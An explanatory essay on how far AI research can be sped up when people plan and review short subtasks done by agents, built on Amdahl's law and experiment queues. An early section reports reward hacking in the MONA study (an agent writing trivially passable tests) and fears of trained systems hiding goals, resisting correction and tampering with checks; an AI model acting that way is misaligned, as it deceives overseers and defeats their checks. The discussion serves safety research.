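# Limits on the speed of AI research split into short tasks: experiments in sequence, and human planning and review

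## What it means to split AI research into short tasks

AI research and development is the work of building AI systems and finding ways to improve them. Most of it is experimental. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to a model's internal structure or training data, writes code to try it, runs the code on specialised chips and checks whether the result got better. AI systems already do part of this work, and the large developers want them to do much more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the head of OpenAI as expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028.

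One way to use AI for AI research is to train a single system to run whole projects, from idea to conclusion, for weeks at a time. Another is to have people run each project and give AI systems only small pieces of it, which people specify in advance and check on completion. This second approach is called decomposed research, and each small piece is a subtask. How well it can work depends on what a research project consists of.

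### One round of research

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published eight one-hour interviews with AI researchers and engineers. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, used their accounts to sort the work into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating with colleagues, and studying other people's work. Owen counts writing and debugging the code as part of designing experiments.

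One interviewee had spent at least a month trying out variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and the computing power it needs rises steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention reduces this by relating each word to only some of the others. A researcher who wants to try it starts by reading what other groups have done, then forms a hypothesis, such as that one variant will need less computing power without making the model worse. Owen's interviewees distinguished two levels of planning at this stage, the broad choice of direction (whether to work on attention at all) and the detailed plan (which variant to test, on how large a model, and compared with what). The researcher then writes and debugs the code, finds free chips, submits the job and watches for crashes. If the model comes out slightly worse on long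 documents, someone has to work out whether the idea or the code is at fault, then decide whether to drop the variant, adjust it or try it on a bigger model, and the next round starts from that decision.

In practice, Owen's interviewees moved back and forth between the stages, and some rounds contained smaller ones. A strange result halfway through the coding, for example, needs its own small hypothesis and experiment. One interviewee estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five iterations of debugging. So nobody can list all the subtasks on the first day, and someone has to keep adding to the list as results come in.

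Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning matters enormously, yet they seemed to spend little dedicated time on it. All eight described coding and debugging as time-consuming. These are the impressions of a few people, unsupported by time logs, and they date from before AI agents could do much. Two interviewees expected that within five years AI would write and run experiments from a plain-language description, but another thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent was a very optimistic upper limit. The optimists were right about coding before the five years were up. Chan and colleagues note that by the start of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was describing excellent engineers who hand almost all their coding to AI.

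### What the training rewards

AI agents do this work. An agent is a language model with additions such as a working memory and the ability to use tools. It reads a task and runs a command. It then reads the output, picks the next command and runs it, and repeats this until it stops.

Developers make agents good at this partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, someone or something scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is one of the techniques used after a model's initial training, and in the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing part of recent capability gains to that later stage.

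Short-horizon training scores an agent only on the immediate result of a short task. For example, an agent might have up to an hour to find out why a training script crashes and repair it. The agent earns its reward if the script then runs and passes its tests, and nothing that happens to the script afterwards affects the score.

In an assignment made up by one of Owen's interviewees, a model gets 75 per cent on some test, and an agent must figure out how to reach the 80 per cent the company wants. If long-horizon training rewards the agent for the final percentage, that reward covers weeks of work and perhaps hundreds of choices, such as which data to collect, which experiments to skip and what to put in the progress reports. Training strengthens whatever pattern of choices raised the percentage, including choices that no human noticed or would have liked.

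The difference has a simple mathematical form, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out for Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to pick the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

Here $r(s_i, a)$ is the immediate reward, the sum covers the rewards of all later steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily those later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. An agent trained this way might be very short-sighted, so Farquhar and colleagues add a second reward, an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. The foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement, and the agent's reward does not depend on what actually happens later.

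They tried this on a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a two-step job. The agent first wrote test cases for a programming problem and earned a reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Then it wrote the program, which was scored partly on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that it never saw. Under the short-sighted method, the measured reward was lower but the programs were much better. No overseer had to spot the trick, because the easy tests only raised the reward in the second step, and this method didn't use that reward to train the first step.

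A research project has far more than two steps, and the designers built the task to make the trick possible. The mechanism still applies to research projects, because it does not depend on the number of steps.

### Why split the work at all

The simpler of the two reasons is that short tasks are easier to check. A person can compare one script or one chart with its specification. Checking a long run is harder because, according to Farquhar and colleagues, the agent has time to interfere with the tools that people use to check it, there are many more decisions to review, and the work drifts into situations that people do not know well. They cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they saw that it was brilliant. This does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly.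 A research project has no such exact score, so reviewers may be unable to tell whether a baffling choice is an excellent idea or a way of gaming the measure.

The other reason is the fear that a system will develop hidden goals. Training that rewards a system for steering a long project to a good result also rewards whatever helps along the way, which could include holding on to resources, avoiding correction and looking more successful than it is. The system might come to pursue these things without showing it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest formal version of this point. They show that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas their method limits that incentive to the present ones.

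Even with short tasks, an agent can still cheat within a single subtask or flatter its reviewer, and it may have picked up unwanted tendencies elsewhere in its training. Multi-step cheating could also return when Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer's approval depend on real outcomes. If reviewers of decomposed research wait to see how the project went and then score each subtask accordingly, they are in effect training over a long horizon again. Performance also suffers, because an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss was too large to justify using the method on the systems of the day, whose risks they considered limited. They intended it for much stronger systems.

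### From Drexler's services to the scheme with people in charge

The idea of getting powerful AI out of many bounded tasks is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could speed up its own development through a collection of specialised services, without a general agent. Drexler pointed out that research and development already consists of component tasks that people can inspect, rearrange and automate bit by bit. This differed from the common picture at the time, in which one general-purpose agent improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. Drexler's favourite example was a translation system, which might need enormous knowledge of the world but finishes its job at the last sentence of the text, and doesn't need to preserve itself or gather resources to do it. On this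 view, a bounded task need not produce open-ended goals, however intelligent the system that performs it.

Drexler wrote this proposal between 2016 and 2018 and supported it with arguments but no experiments. Part of it fits current models poorly. Drexler expected each component to be specialized for its task, but a model that repairs a training script today can also draft a plan for the whole project. If the model's work stays bounded, it is because people train it on bounded tasks and assign it bounded tasks.

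Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow the research down. People can take part in the research loop, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for danger. In Drexler's view, only taking part causes delay, and taking part is optional.

That answer doesn't work for the stricter scheme considered here, in which people keep the orchestration: they choose, specify and order the subtasks, review the results and decide what those results imply. Each round therefore needs a person at least twice, once to specify the subtask and once to review the result. In the sparse attention project, a researcher would write a specification such as "replace the attention layer in this code with the following variant; the work is complete when these tests pass". An agent would do it in one bounded run. The researcher would then read the result and write the next specification,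 perhaps for the training run or for a repair.

Owen observed that in current practice, senior researchers often supply the idea and junior ones carry it out, which suggests that people can separate planning from the rest of the work. But one interviewee cautioned that when the work is new, writing the code yourself shows you all the decisions it contains, and you need to know them when something breaks. Another asked how to tell, when an agent reports that a method failed, whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

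In 2024, the capabilities of AI systems determined how research was divided between human planning and machine execution, but by 2026 people had more choice about the division. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They also expect that, as AI takes over more of the research pipeline, human work could shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly.

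### Faster researchers and faster progress

"AI doubles the speed of research" can mean that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast, or as much as doubling the number of researchers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates the first meaning from the effect of hiring. He defines researcher speedup as the factor by which researchers would have to do everything faster to match the help that AI gives them. In a chain of dependent steps, researchers who each work twice as fast can halve the time their own work takes, but doubling the number of researchers at the old pace may not shorten the chain at all.

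Progress speedup is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than before. It is usually smaller than the researcher speedup behind it, because progress also needs computing power for experiments and training, and faster researchers do not create more chips. Kwa quotes a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{progress speedup} \approx (\text{researcher speedup})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in computing power})^{0.45}$$

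With computing power held constant, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast for progress to double. The formula's exponents are guesses, and some other estimates give less progress for the same speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models, estimates that a researcher speedup of 4 would make progress 1.75 times as fast, where the formula gives about 2.1. More chips also speed up progress, even when AI contributes nothing. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same formula multiplies the input to research by about 1.6. It therefore matters whether a reported figure measures progress or researcher speed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave Anthropic's pace of development as about twice that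 of a year earlier, which is a measure of progress and doesn't directly give the researcher speedup.

Decomposed research can make coding and debugging very fast, but experiments still take as long as they did before, and people still plan and review at human speed. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for the effect of speeding up only part of a job, gives a first estimate of the overall speedup. If that speedup is too small to keep up with competitors, developers may give up the scheme and hand the planning to a system trained on long projects.

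## The speedup formula and a worked example

Amdahl's law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. In a three-page conference paper without equations, Amdahl (1967) disputed the view of some engineers that single computers had reached their limit and that large gains could come only from connecting many machines to work on one problem. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed in everyday use were for data housekeeping, and this share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so it could not be split among extra processors. On a machine built for a single purpose, engineers might cut it by half, but were unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that even if everything else became instant, such a machine would run at most five to seven times as fast.

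The formula that later writers drew from this takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time, and a new tool can speed up a share $p$ of it. The remaining share, $1-p$, is the serial fraction, the part of the original time that goes to work the tool leaves alone. If the tool does its share $s$ times as fast, that share now takes $p/s$, while the rest still takes $1-p$. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

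$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As $s$ grows, $p/s$ shrinks towards zero but $1-p$ stays the same, so the speedup can never exceed $1/(1-p)$. With housekeeping cut to 20 per cent, for example, the limit is 1/0.2, or 5, the lower of Amdahl's two figures. The same limit follows from the economic model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) if automated work cannot replace human work at all.

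### One round in numbers

Take the sparse attention project again and give it round figures. One round, from a plan to a verdict on the result, lasts 24 hours:

- a person plans the next test (2 hours)
- someone writes and debugs the code (10 hours)
- the experiment runs (8 hours)
- someone analyses the output (3 hours)
- a person judges what the result means for the project (1 hour).

These figures are made up, and they leave out nights, weekends and time spent waiting for chips. But the large share for coding fits what Owen's interviewees described in 2024.

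If AI agents do the coding and analysis ten times as fast, those 13 hours shrink to 1.3. The other 11 hours, 8 for the experiment and 3 for human thought, don't change, so the round takes 12.3 hours and the speedup is 24/12.3, or 1.95. If coding and analysis took no time, the round would still last 11 hours, and the speedup would be 24/11, or 2.18.

| Speed of coding and analysis | Length of a round (hours) | Speedup |
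|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 17.5 | 1.37 |
| 5 times as fast | 13.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 times as fast | 12.3 | 1.95 |
| 100 times as fast | 11.1 | 2.16 |
| instant | 11.0 | 2.18 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from twice as fast to ten times as fast saves more than five hours a round, but going from ten times to a hundred times saves only about 70 minutes. A developer whose coding agents are already ten times as fast gains little from better ones, but a good deal from shortening the other 11 hours.

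Hill and Marty express this as two corollaries in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*: speeding up a small part of a job has little effect, and the parts that nobody speeds up come to limit the whole. At the start, human planning and judgement take 3 of the round's 24 hours, or an eighth. Once coding and analysis are instant, planning and judgement still take 3 hours, but the round takes only 11, so their share rises to more than a quarter. The experiment's share rises from a third to almost three quarters.

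In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI system that makes coding about 100 times as fast. They estimate an overall speedup of only 5, because researchers would still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. That is still more than twice the ceiling in the table, mostly because they expect the experiments themselves to change.

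### More workers or faster workers

The formula can describe a step that gets faster, as Hill and Marty use it, or work divided among many processors, as Amdahl had in mind. In the second case, the number of processors, $N$, replaces $s$. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, give a textbook example in which four processors share 80 per cent of a job, for a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/4), or 2.5. One processor that did the same 80 per cent four times as fast would give the same speedup. Unlike the single faster processor, however, the four processors need work that splits into four equal parts, none of which has to wait for another.

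AI systems can offer both advantages, since an agent may write a script in a fraction of the time a person needs, and a developer can run many copies of the agent. Within one round of the example project, working faster helps more than adding workers. One agent that worked ten times as fast as a programmer could finish the ten-hour coding step in one hour, but ten programmers probably could not, because they would have to run the code and see what breaks before they could fix it.

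How much extra workers help depends on which tasks have to wait for others. Planners draw this as a diagram with a box for each task and an arrow from each task to every task that needs its result. Suppose a researcher spends an hour specifying a comparison of three attention variants, each variant then takes four hours to code, and comparing them takes one more hour. The diagram has one box on the left, arrows from it to three boxes in the middle, and an arrow from each of those to one box on the right.

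The total work is 1 + 12 + 1, or 14 hours. The critical path, the longest chain of steps each of which must wait for the one before it, is 1 + 4 + 1, or 6 hours. Computer scientists also call it the span, as in the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a course text. The job can't take less time than the total work divided by the number of workers, and it can't take less time than the critical path. Utrecht University's *Work & Span* adds an upper limit, so that for $P$ workers the time $T_P$ lies between two bounds:

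$$\max\left(\frac{\text{work}}{P},\ \text{span}\right) \;\le\; T_P \;\le\; \frac{\text{work}}{P} + \text{span}$$

For two workers, the bounds are 7 and 13 hours. The actual time is 10 hours, because one worker has to code two variants in a row. Three workers finish in 6 hours, and adding more doesn't shorten this.

Kelley and Walker (1959) developed critical-path planning for engineering projects at the chemical company du Pont and described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. A delay to a job on the critical path delays the whole project by about as much, while other jobs have some slack, meaning they can run somewhat late without delaying the project. Speeding up a job with slack therefore doesn't finish the project sooner. If an agent codes variant A in one hour and the other two variants still take four hours, the comparison starts no earlier.

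Du Pont's planners could draw their diagrams in advance because they knew what order the jobs had to follow, such as making the forms before pouring the concrete. Kelley and Walker thought a version for uncertain durations would be useful for applied research, but they found no satisfactory way to measure how critical a job is when its duration is uncertain. An AI research project is even harder to diagram, because the jobs in each round depend on the results of the previous one.

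In the example project, the five steps of a round must run in sequence, so the critical path is the full 24 hours. Extra workers cannot shorten it unless they can split one of the steps. The tenfold figure therefore refers to the agents' speed, regardless of their number.

### When the assumptions fail

The ceiling of 2.18 assumes that the project still needs the same number of rounds, that the steps AI does not directly speed up take as long as before, and that nobody spends extra time on coordination. In research, any of these assumptions can fail, which can raise or lower the speedup.

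Better choices of experiment could reduce the number of rounds. The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes the *AI 2027* team using this point against Amdahl's law. The team imagined an AI system that chooses experiments superbly but doesn't speed up their implementation, which takes half of the researchers' time. The formula would cap the speedup at 2, but progress could more than double if the choices were good enough. In the example project, halving the number of rounds would double the speedup from 1.95 to 3.9.

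The critic replied that AI research contains many different activities, from cleaning data to safety evaluations, and that progress is not simply the product of two factors. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI systems would probably acquire later than coding. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the same critic admitted misunderstanding parts of the forecast but still found its highest speedups, which reach 2,000, hard to accept. The *AI 2027* team's point is much easier to accept for a factor of two or three. It is harder to apply to decomposed research for a different reason. People still choose the experiments, so the number of rounds falls only if they choose better, perhaps because agents give them more thorough analyses.

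The amount of work can also grow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts had different pictures of automation in mind. In one, which the report names after Amdahl's law, AI takes over some activities and the rest limit the pace. In another, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. If each round of the example project came to need two more hours of such work, instant coding and analysis would give a speedup of 24/13, or about 1.85.

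Kokotajlo and Lifland get most of their extra speedup from shortening the remaining steps. With cheap and fast coding, they expect teams to redesign experiments to need less computing power, and guess that this alone would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. They guess the same range for avoiding waste, because agents could look for bugs before an experiment starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the outcome is clear. They get a further factor of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating the chips on one project at a time. They estimate that a team given all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them would currently go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team might go almost five times as fast.

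They also add a little for more elaborate experiments and subtract a little because copies of one AI system share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5. They stress that all of these factors are guesses, and they have since replaced the model. But the mechanism is sound. If smaller and better-supervised experiments took 4 hours instead of 8, a round with coding and analysis ten times as fast would last 8.3 hours. The speedup would be 2.89, well above the ceiling of 2.18, because the serial fraction would be smaller. The elasticity of substitution between coding and chips determines how far abundant coding can make up for scarce chips in this way. The ceiling of 2.18 assumes that this elasticity is zero.

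The remaining steps can also become longer. Agents that write code quickly can produce more experiments than the chips can run at once, so experiments have to wait. Judging a result may also take longer when the judge did not write the code and doesn't know what decisions went into it. If judgement took 3 hours instead of 1, the overall speedup from agents that do their steps ten times faster would fall from 1.95 to 1.68.

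Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of a single processor but deliver only 1.8 times its performance, because they would interfere with each other. Similarly, Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. According to the entry *Brooks's Law*, the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, but the effort needed to communicate and merge their work grows with the square of that number. Splitting research into subtasks also adds handoff work, because each subtask must be specified and reviewed.

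On the other hand, AI could reduce coordination by letting fewer people do the same work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people directing AI agents and finds that the best human team size shrinks as the agents improve. For example, a researcher with fast agents doesn't need to meet with the three colleagues who used to write the code.

### Gustafson's reply

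In 1986 Alan Karp, also at IBM, offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times as fast on a parallel computer as on a single processor. Denning (1988) points out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that Karp was in effect betting that sequential operations always take up at least 0.5% of a practical program.

Two years later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for simulations of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow (Gustafson, 1988, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*). The serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200.

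Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone uses a bigger computer to run the same problem sooner. People keep the waiting time roughly constant and enlarge the problem, for example with a finer grid or more time steps. Loading the program and similar serial work take about as long as before, so nearly all the growth is in work that the processors can share. If $s'$ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need $s' + N(1-s')$ times as long for the enlarged problem. This is the scaled speedup:

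$$\text{scaled speedup} = N + (1-N)\,s'$$

With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.4 per cent, it comes to about 1,020.

This result is consistent with Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two laws are identical. Amdahl's serial share is a fraction of the time on one processor, and Gustafson's is a fraction of the time on the parallel machine. Work that takes 0.4 per cent of the time on 1,024 processors would take only about four millionths of the time that a single processor needs for the same enlarged problem. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives 1,020. Parallel machines are useful, as Gustafson argued, but Amdahl's law still limits how much sooner they can finish a job of fixed size.

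Under Gustafson's reasoning, the example project's round still takes 24 hours, and the agents, now ten times as fast, work for the full 13 hours. They would do what used to take 130 hours of coding and analysis, so each round would contain 5.9 times as much work, which is the scaled speedup. Researchers would still wait 24 hours for the result, and would learn more from it only if the additional code and analysis made the experiment more informative.

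Laboratories are more likely to spend the spare capacity on additional projects. Running ten projects at once speeds up research when the parts of the question don't depend on one another. If a laboratory wants to know which of twenty attention variants works best, testing ten at a time gives the answer after two rounds instead of twenty, provided there are enough chips and people. Parallel projects also help when nobody knows which of several approaches will work and one success is enough. But when each plan in a twenty-round project depends on the previous result, the rounds have to run in sequence. Running other projects alongside it gives the laboratory more answers but doesn't finish any project sooner.

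Researchers disagree about which case is typical of AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary companies with different amounts of time, computing power and research staff. One reader commented that much of the dispute comes from competing intuitions, because some people picture research as a deep, narrow tree of dependent steps and others picture a wide tree with many ways around any slow step. Another comment mentions an exponent of 0.4 as about the harshest penalty in use for adding workers in parallel. With that exponent, 30 times as many workers count as only $30^{0.4}$, or about 3.9, times as many.

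Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses are similar. They think making every researcher thirty times as fast, with the same chips, would speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 7, and then multiplying the number of researchers by thirty would contribute only another factor of 3. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies about both changes combined, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The main finding was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

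Gustafson's reply is also hard to apply to decomposed research because it worked at Sandia, where the serial part hardly grew with the problem. When people direct the research, every additional project needs another 2 hours of planning and 1 hour of judgement in each round. Similarly, in Liang's model, better agents reduce the human hours per unit of work, but twice the work still takes twice the hours. Liang assumes this proportionality instead of measuring it, and lists cases where it would not hold, such as when a single high-level decision settles many smaller ones or automatic tests replace inspection by a person. Unrelated projects would each need their own plan, but twenty versions of one attention variant could fit both exceptions, because a researcher can write one specification with twenty settings and rank the results by one score.

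## Experiments that must wait for earlier results

Once agents code and analyse ten times as fast, a round of the example project lasts 12.3 hours, and the experiment takes 8 of them. Planning for the next round has to wait for the experiment's result. The delay has three causes: one experiment may depend logically on the result of another, a training run takes time, and the chips may be busy when a researcher needs them. More agents, more chips and better judgement each help with only some of these.

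### Why experiments have to wait

Logical dependence means that researchers need the result of one experiment to know which is worth running next. For example, if a sparse attention variant does badly on long documents, they would repeat the experiment if the cause was a bug in the code, but try a different variant if the idea was bad.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that nobody could have planned at the start, because the problem it addressed only appeared in a trained model. Four AI agents had eight chips each and 104 hours to turn a small language model, fresh from its initial training, into a useful assistant. After a first stage of further training, one agent found that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as it did in the tests for five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this, because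 it used answers chosen with some randomness, and those rarely got stuck. The agent then had the model produce a quarter of its practice answers by always choosing the most likely next word. With this change and a rebuilt set of training problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

The agents' final model was also built directly from earlier ones. It went through four stages of training and merging, each starting from models that the previous stage had produced. A later stage therefore could not have begun early, even if someone had correctly guessed that it would help.

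Adding more agents and chips does not remove the need to wait for earlier results. Better judgement reduces it, because a researcher who picks informative experiments needs to run fewer of them in sequence.

A training run is itself a sequence of many small adjustments to a model, each starting from the result of the last. Engineers can spread a run over more chips, but the chips then have to wait for one another. In the reinforcement learning that Zhou and colleagues recorded, each step waited for the longest answer in its batch, which left chips almost idle for 155 chip-hours. Agents can also shorten runs by writing more efficient training code. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta whose early experiments took 6 to 10 hours each. After changes such as reporting intermediate results less often, the median fell to about three and a half hours, though the later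 experiments also differed in other ways.

Queues for shared chips can also delay experiments. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored 319 chips shared by researchers at a university for *Plenty of Room in the Middle*. Over ten days in autumn 2024, the median job that needed one chip waited nearly 2 hours, and the median job that needed several waited 2 days. If the example project had to wait 2 days for chips in every round, its 12.3-hour round would last about 60 hours, and faster agents would hardly shorten it. Chemists and chemical engineers used most of that cluster, so its waiting times may not be typical of AI laboratories.

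Researchers at AI companies also have to wait for chips. A Bloomberg News article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) quotes Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, as saying that Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024. Some people gave up their projects as a result. Fortune (2026) reports that even Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, doesn't have enough for its own research teams. Large runs are a common reason for the shortage. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that in a cluster used only to develop language models, small jobs were the most common, but large ones took most of the chip time.

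More chips and better scheduling both shorten queues. Sheinberg and colleagues found that the chips in their cluster used only 29 per cent of their computing capacity while people waited for days. One reason was that only about a fifth of users' time requests were within a factor of two of what the job needed, so the scheduler was working from inaccurate estimates. More agents, however, can make queues longer. Other sciences have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in September 2026. Of these, 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

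### How long agents wait

The clearest measurements come from systems in which agents choose their own experiments. Nobody has to approve each step, so almost all the remaining delay comes from the experiments.

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, wrote a set of rules that turn ordinary coding agents into research assistants. In one test, an agent worked for more than 20 hours without human intervention, looking for improvements to Muon, a method for adjusting a language model during training. It documented over 40 experiments on a small language model, and its best version of Muon improved the model's predictions of text by about 5 per cent on a standard measure. Zimmer and colleagues note that an agent typically needs less than a minute to implement an idea. The agent spent most of the session waiting for training runs to finish, even though it ran independent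 experiments side by side, one on each chip.

They do not break down the 20 hours further, but Zhou and colleagues break down their 104-hour campaign. Their agents spent about 9 per cent of the time working and 87 per cent waiting for jobs. A typical agent turn lasted 4 seconds, while a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full test of a model took 26 minutes. By Amdahl's formula, agents that needed no time at all would have made the campaign only 1/0.91, or 1.1, times as fast. More agents would not have helped much either, because jobs already occupied the chips for 93 per cent of the available time.

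The pace is similar over longer periods. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes agents that ran four projects for more than 30 days and completed two to four experiments a day on each. The example project would complete about two rounds a day if it had fast agents and people were available at all hours.

### METR's tabletop exercise

In March 2026 METR described a game that simulated research with much stronger AI systems. Kwa ran the game, in which one manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities at the time. They pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning that the systems succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about 200 hours. The systems also succeeded at 80 per cent of 40-hour tasks and worked twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026. In the game, everyone outside METR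 still had the real technology of February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

The exercise took two hours and covered two simulated days in four turns of half a day each. Each turn began with a five-minute meeting, after which the players had ten minutes to simulate five hours of work. They entered their own actions and those of their agents in a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour.

Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could have with the tools of February 2026, or one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa points out that the imagined time horizon was 17 times the real one. If that gives a speedup of 3, then speedup grows roughly as the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so doubling the time horizon would increase the speedup by about 30 per cent.

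The players' habits changed along with their speed. They had no time to develop ideas before trying them, because an agent could build a first version within a couple of hours. They needed to save long, well-defined jobs for the night, when agents could do work that would take a human perhaps 200 hours. Human feedback and the time needed to start new runs soon became limits.

Kwa describes this kind of work as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, an agent writes and corrects code within minutes. The next takes hours, because a researcher must look at the results and run short experiments. The outermost takes days or weeks and includes training runs, data collection from human participants and peer review. Agents greatly speed up the innermost loop but hardly speed up the outermost.

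To illustrate this, Kwa sketched a future METR project on whether several AI systems could work together to sabotage research. The project takes about 42 days but includes only about 8 hours of agent work, not counting the time spent running tests. A person spends two days on the design, and an agent then writes all the code in three hours. Over the next ten days, the agent runs the tests on public models (5 days) while METR waits for access to an unreleased model (10 days) and further training adapts some public models for sabotage (10 days). More tests and several rounds of review follow. The longest review is a 14-day check by the laboratory that supplied the unreleased model.

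In this sketch, agents that worked instantly would save 8 hours out of about 1,000, or less than 1 per cent. Cutting the further training from ten days to five would not by itself finish the project any sooner, because METR would still be waiting for access to the unreleased model.

The estimate of a three- to fivefold speedup is weak evidence. No AI system did any of the work, and when a task had no clear test of success, Kwa decided as game master how well the simulated AI had done. The participants judged their own speedup, and Kwa warns that they may have overestimated how much they would really have finished. There were only three participants, and their job is to evaluate AI systems, which differs from developing them. Two simulated days are also too short for any ten-day training run or two-week review to finish, so the estimate mostly applies to the inner loops. The 42-day project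 illustrates how the outer loop could affect that speedup, but Kwa invented its timeline and expects people to adapt, for example by running several projects at once.

### Researchers who think thirty times as fast

The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 considered a more extreme case, a company with thirty times as many researchers, all thinking thirty times as fast, but with a supply of chips that keeps growing at the usual rate. One of them said experiments would still limit progress because a backlog of them was already waiting for computing power, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speedup.

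Their estimates, shown in the table as factors, differed widely. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project. The figures for overall progress are converted from answers such as "ten years of progress in four or five years".

| Researcher | One past project | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
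| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | some gain | more than 1.5 to 2 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 20 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researcher 1 expected almost no gain from this, while researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain. Interviewees also disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. Another believed a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so choosing better could make a large difference.

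Even the most optimistic of the five people Forethought asked expected 900 times as much mental work to make progress only 20 times as fast. Five people found through Forethought's own contacts can't settle these questions, and they answered before agents could run experiments by themselves. The scenario also has no human planners or reviewers, so it leaves out the other limit on research split into short tasks.

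### Smaller trials, early stopping and parallel search

Researchers can reduce waiting by trying an idea on a small scale first. In the example project, a researcher could test each variant on a smaller model for 2 hours and run the full 8-hour experiment only if the trial looked promising. If a quarter of the variants passed, the average would be 2 + 8/4, or 4 hours per variant. With run time halved, agents ten times as fast would give a speedup of 2.89.

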